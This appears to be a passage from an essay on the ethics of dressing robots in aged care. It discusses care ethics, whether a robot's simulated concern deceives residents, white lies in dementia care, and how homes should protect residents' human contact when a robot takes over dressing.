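Better rules for the robot can fix leading questions and repeated requests, but not the problem in the last row of the table. A woman who can choose only between the robot at eight and a carer at noon has a poor choice, however politely the robot offers it, and only the home can give her a better one.

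### The other half of the relationship

Care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy, starts from relationships between people who depend on one another. Townsend and colleagues mention it when they choose their principles, and think Ross's list of duties could expand to include its concerns. The rules they work out, however, do not cover the relationship between the user and the people who used to dress her.

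In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the person receiving care responds. The response is part of care because it shows whether the work met the need. If a carer buttons a woman's cardigan perfectly and she takes it off as soon as he leaves, he has not finished caring for her.

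On this reading, a robot can partly meet the argument's requirement. It can check whether she is comfortable, notice that she has taken the cardigan off, and dress her differently the next day. A rule that ends with "dressing complete" leaves out this follow-up. A second rule can add it by having the robot ask, ten minutes after dressing her, whether anything is too tight, and store her answer.

On a more demanding view, care involves two people who can affect each other. A resident who once worked as a seamstress may offer to mend her carer's loose hem, ask after his children, or forgive him for being late. In those moments she is giving something as well as receiving care. She can say the same things to a robot, but it has no hem to mend, no children and no need for forgiveness.

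Not every care task seems to require a relationship. Some people would rather have a machine wash or undress them because no person is there to see, just as many prefer to withdraw money from a cash machine. But this does not show that a person can do without caring relationships altogether.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, turned Tronto's ideas into guidance for designers in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). She compares robots that lift a patient on their own with ones that a human carer operates, which keep the carer beside the patient. A dressing robot could work in the second way, taking the weight of a patient's stiff arm while the carer guides the sleeve. This would spare the carer's back and let the two keep talking.

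A test should therefore look beyond the dressing session. For a month before the robot arrives and a month after, an observer could record how often each resident does something for another person, such as giving advice, telling a story to somebody who wants to hear it, or mending a hem. If the number falls, residents are doing less for others, and making the robot more polite would not reverse that.

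### Pretending to care

A polite robot will eventually say something like "I'm sorry, I was worried about you." Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, are among the best-known critics who regard such simulated concern as deceptive. They argue, roughly, that the robot has no concern for the user but its words and tone lead her to believe it does, and that giving someone a false belief about who cares for them is wrong even if it makes them happy.

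Townsend and colleagues see the danger. They note that norms of transparency may rule out systems that, from the user's point of view, mimic care. They also want rules for compassionate behaviour, and the two fit together only if a robot can act considerately without seeming to feel anything. Much depends on what it says:

| Sentence | What it claims | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I've stopped. I can call Ana." | What the robot has done and can do | Yes, if it has and can |
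| "You seem upset." | What its detector suggests | Perhaps |
| "I'm sorry that hurt." | Regret, or merely good manners | Depends on how she takes it |
| "I was worried about you all night." | A feeling and a sleepless night | No |

The last sentence is easy to ban, and the first provides most of the benefit. Disclosure is the simplest reply to the critics, and it may be enough for someone like Joan, the retired professor. She knows that the robot is a machine, finds its apologies mildly funny and would miss them if they stopped. Nobody has deceived her, and it would be disrespectful to remove apologies she likes for the sake of honesty.

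*Robots Like Me* (2018) goes further and argues that it may be enough for care robots to behave *as if* they care. If a calm voice slows a resident's breathing whether or not she thinks anybody is behind it, she can benefit without believing anything false, just as people cry at films without thinking the actors have died.

An experiment could test whether the robot comforts residents who don't believe it has feelings. Each resident would alternate weekly between a version that claims to have feelings and one that only reports what it has noticed and done, with the starting version chosen at random. Afterwards, an interviewer would ask each resident how comforting each version was and whether she believes the robot thinks about her when it is switched off. If both versions comfort people equally, the supplier should delete the claims to have feelings. If the first version works better, but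 only for residents who believe that the robot thinks about them, its extra benefit depends on a false belief and the critics are right about it.

Dementia makes disclosure much harder, since a resident may soon forget it, and also complicates the comparison with human honesty. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) points out that caregivers often need misdirection or white lies to provide necessary care without distress or loss of dignity. For example, a woman may refuse to dress because her husband, who died years ago, isn't home yet. Many kind carers would not tell her again that he has died.

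So a robot that told such a lie would not fall below the standard of good human care merely by lying. But a carer decides each time whether a lie is kind and has to answer to the family for it, whereas a rule that permits white lies settles the question in advance for every resident and every morning, including the morning when she is lucid and really wants to know. A cautious rule would forbid the robot to say anything false about her life and have it change the subject truthfully, for example by saying, "Tell me about him while we find your blouse." If she insists on an answer, the robot should fetch somebody.

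None of this answers Sparrow's objection. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) describes a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people, and calls it a dystopia. Sparrow asks readers to consider the objective elements of welfare as well as happiness. On this view, a person whom nobody respects or knows is badly off even if she feels fine. The older viewers who felt more recognised by a gentle robot in the tea-making video are not evidence against him, because a good imitation of recognition would produce the same feeling. Better rules could remove the robot's false sentences, but they couldn't make it a person who knows the older person in its care.

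Sparrow's argument is a strong objection to leaving someone with only robots, but a much weaker one to a robot that pulls on her socks before her daughter visits. Sparrow and Sparrow propose deliberation with older people as the ethical test for robots in aged care, which would give residents a say over the sentences in the table and over which tasks should stay with people.

### A hurried carer and a patient robot

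The carer who finds a chain for the ring has time, knows the resident and likes her. Many residents don't have a carer like that. *Can robots solve our aged care crisis?* (Smith, 2019) reports that Australia's aged care workforce would have to grow two- to threefold before 2050, which means about 2 to 4 per cent a year from 2019. If it doesn't, the realistic alternative to a robot may be a stranger who can stay for ten minutes, or no carer at all until noon.

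Hurried care and robot care tend to fail in different places:

| | Hurried carer | Dressing robot | Could better rules help the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while she chooses a blouse | Often can't | Can, for an hour if necessary | Hardly needed |
| Asking before each garment | May skip it | Does it every time | Yes, if the questions annoy her |
| Noticing the ring | Might, with luck | Only if its sensors and software allow | Partly |
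| Handling a situation nobody foresaw | Improvises | Stops and calls somebody | Partly |
| Caring what happens to her | Usually does, even in a rush | Doesn't | No |
| Receiving something from her | A joke or a thank-you | Nothing | No |

The robot may well dress a resident better than a hurried carer does, since pulling a sleeve too fast hurts her shoulder just as much when the carer is kind. But the last two rows matter too, because a resident with few visitors may get most of her human company while somebody dresses her. Dressing is also when carers notice a bruise or a loose waistband. A rule can require the robot to report both, but a carer can overlook a report on a screen more easily than a thin arm she is holding.

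How much is lost therefore depends on what the home does with the time the robot saves. Suppose one carer has two hours to dress eight residents, or 15 minutes each, and the robot takes over four of them. If the home keeps the carer's hours, she can spend the hour she gains sitting with the four residents the robot dressed. If it halves her hours, the average resident's human contact falls from 15 minutes to seven and a half, and four people get none. The second outcome leads towards the future Sparrow and Sparrow fear, which IEET summarises as robots dominating the care industry while younger people increasingly forget the old.

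No rule inside the robot can prevent this, because the robot doesn't draw up the staff rota. A home could accept a requirement of its own as a condition of using the machine:

> For the first year after the robot arrives, no resident spends less time each week with human carers than she did weekly in the month before it arrived, unless she asks for less. The home records the time and shows the figures to residents and their families every month.
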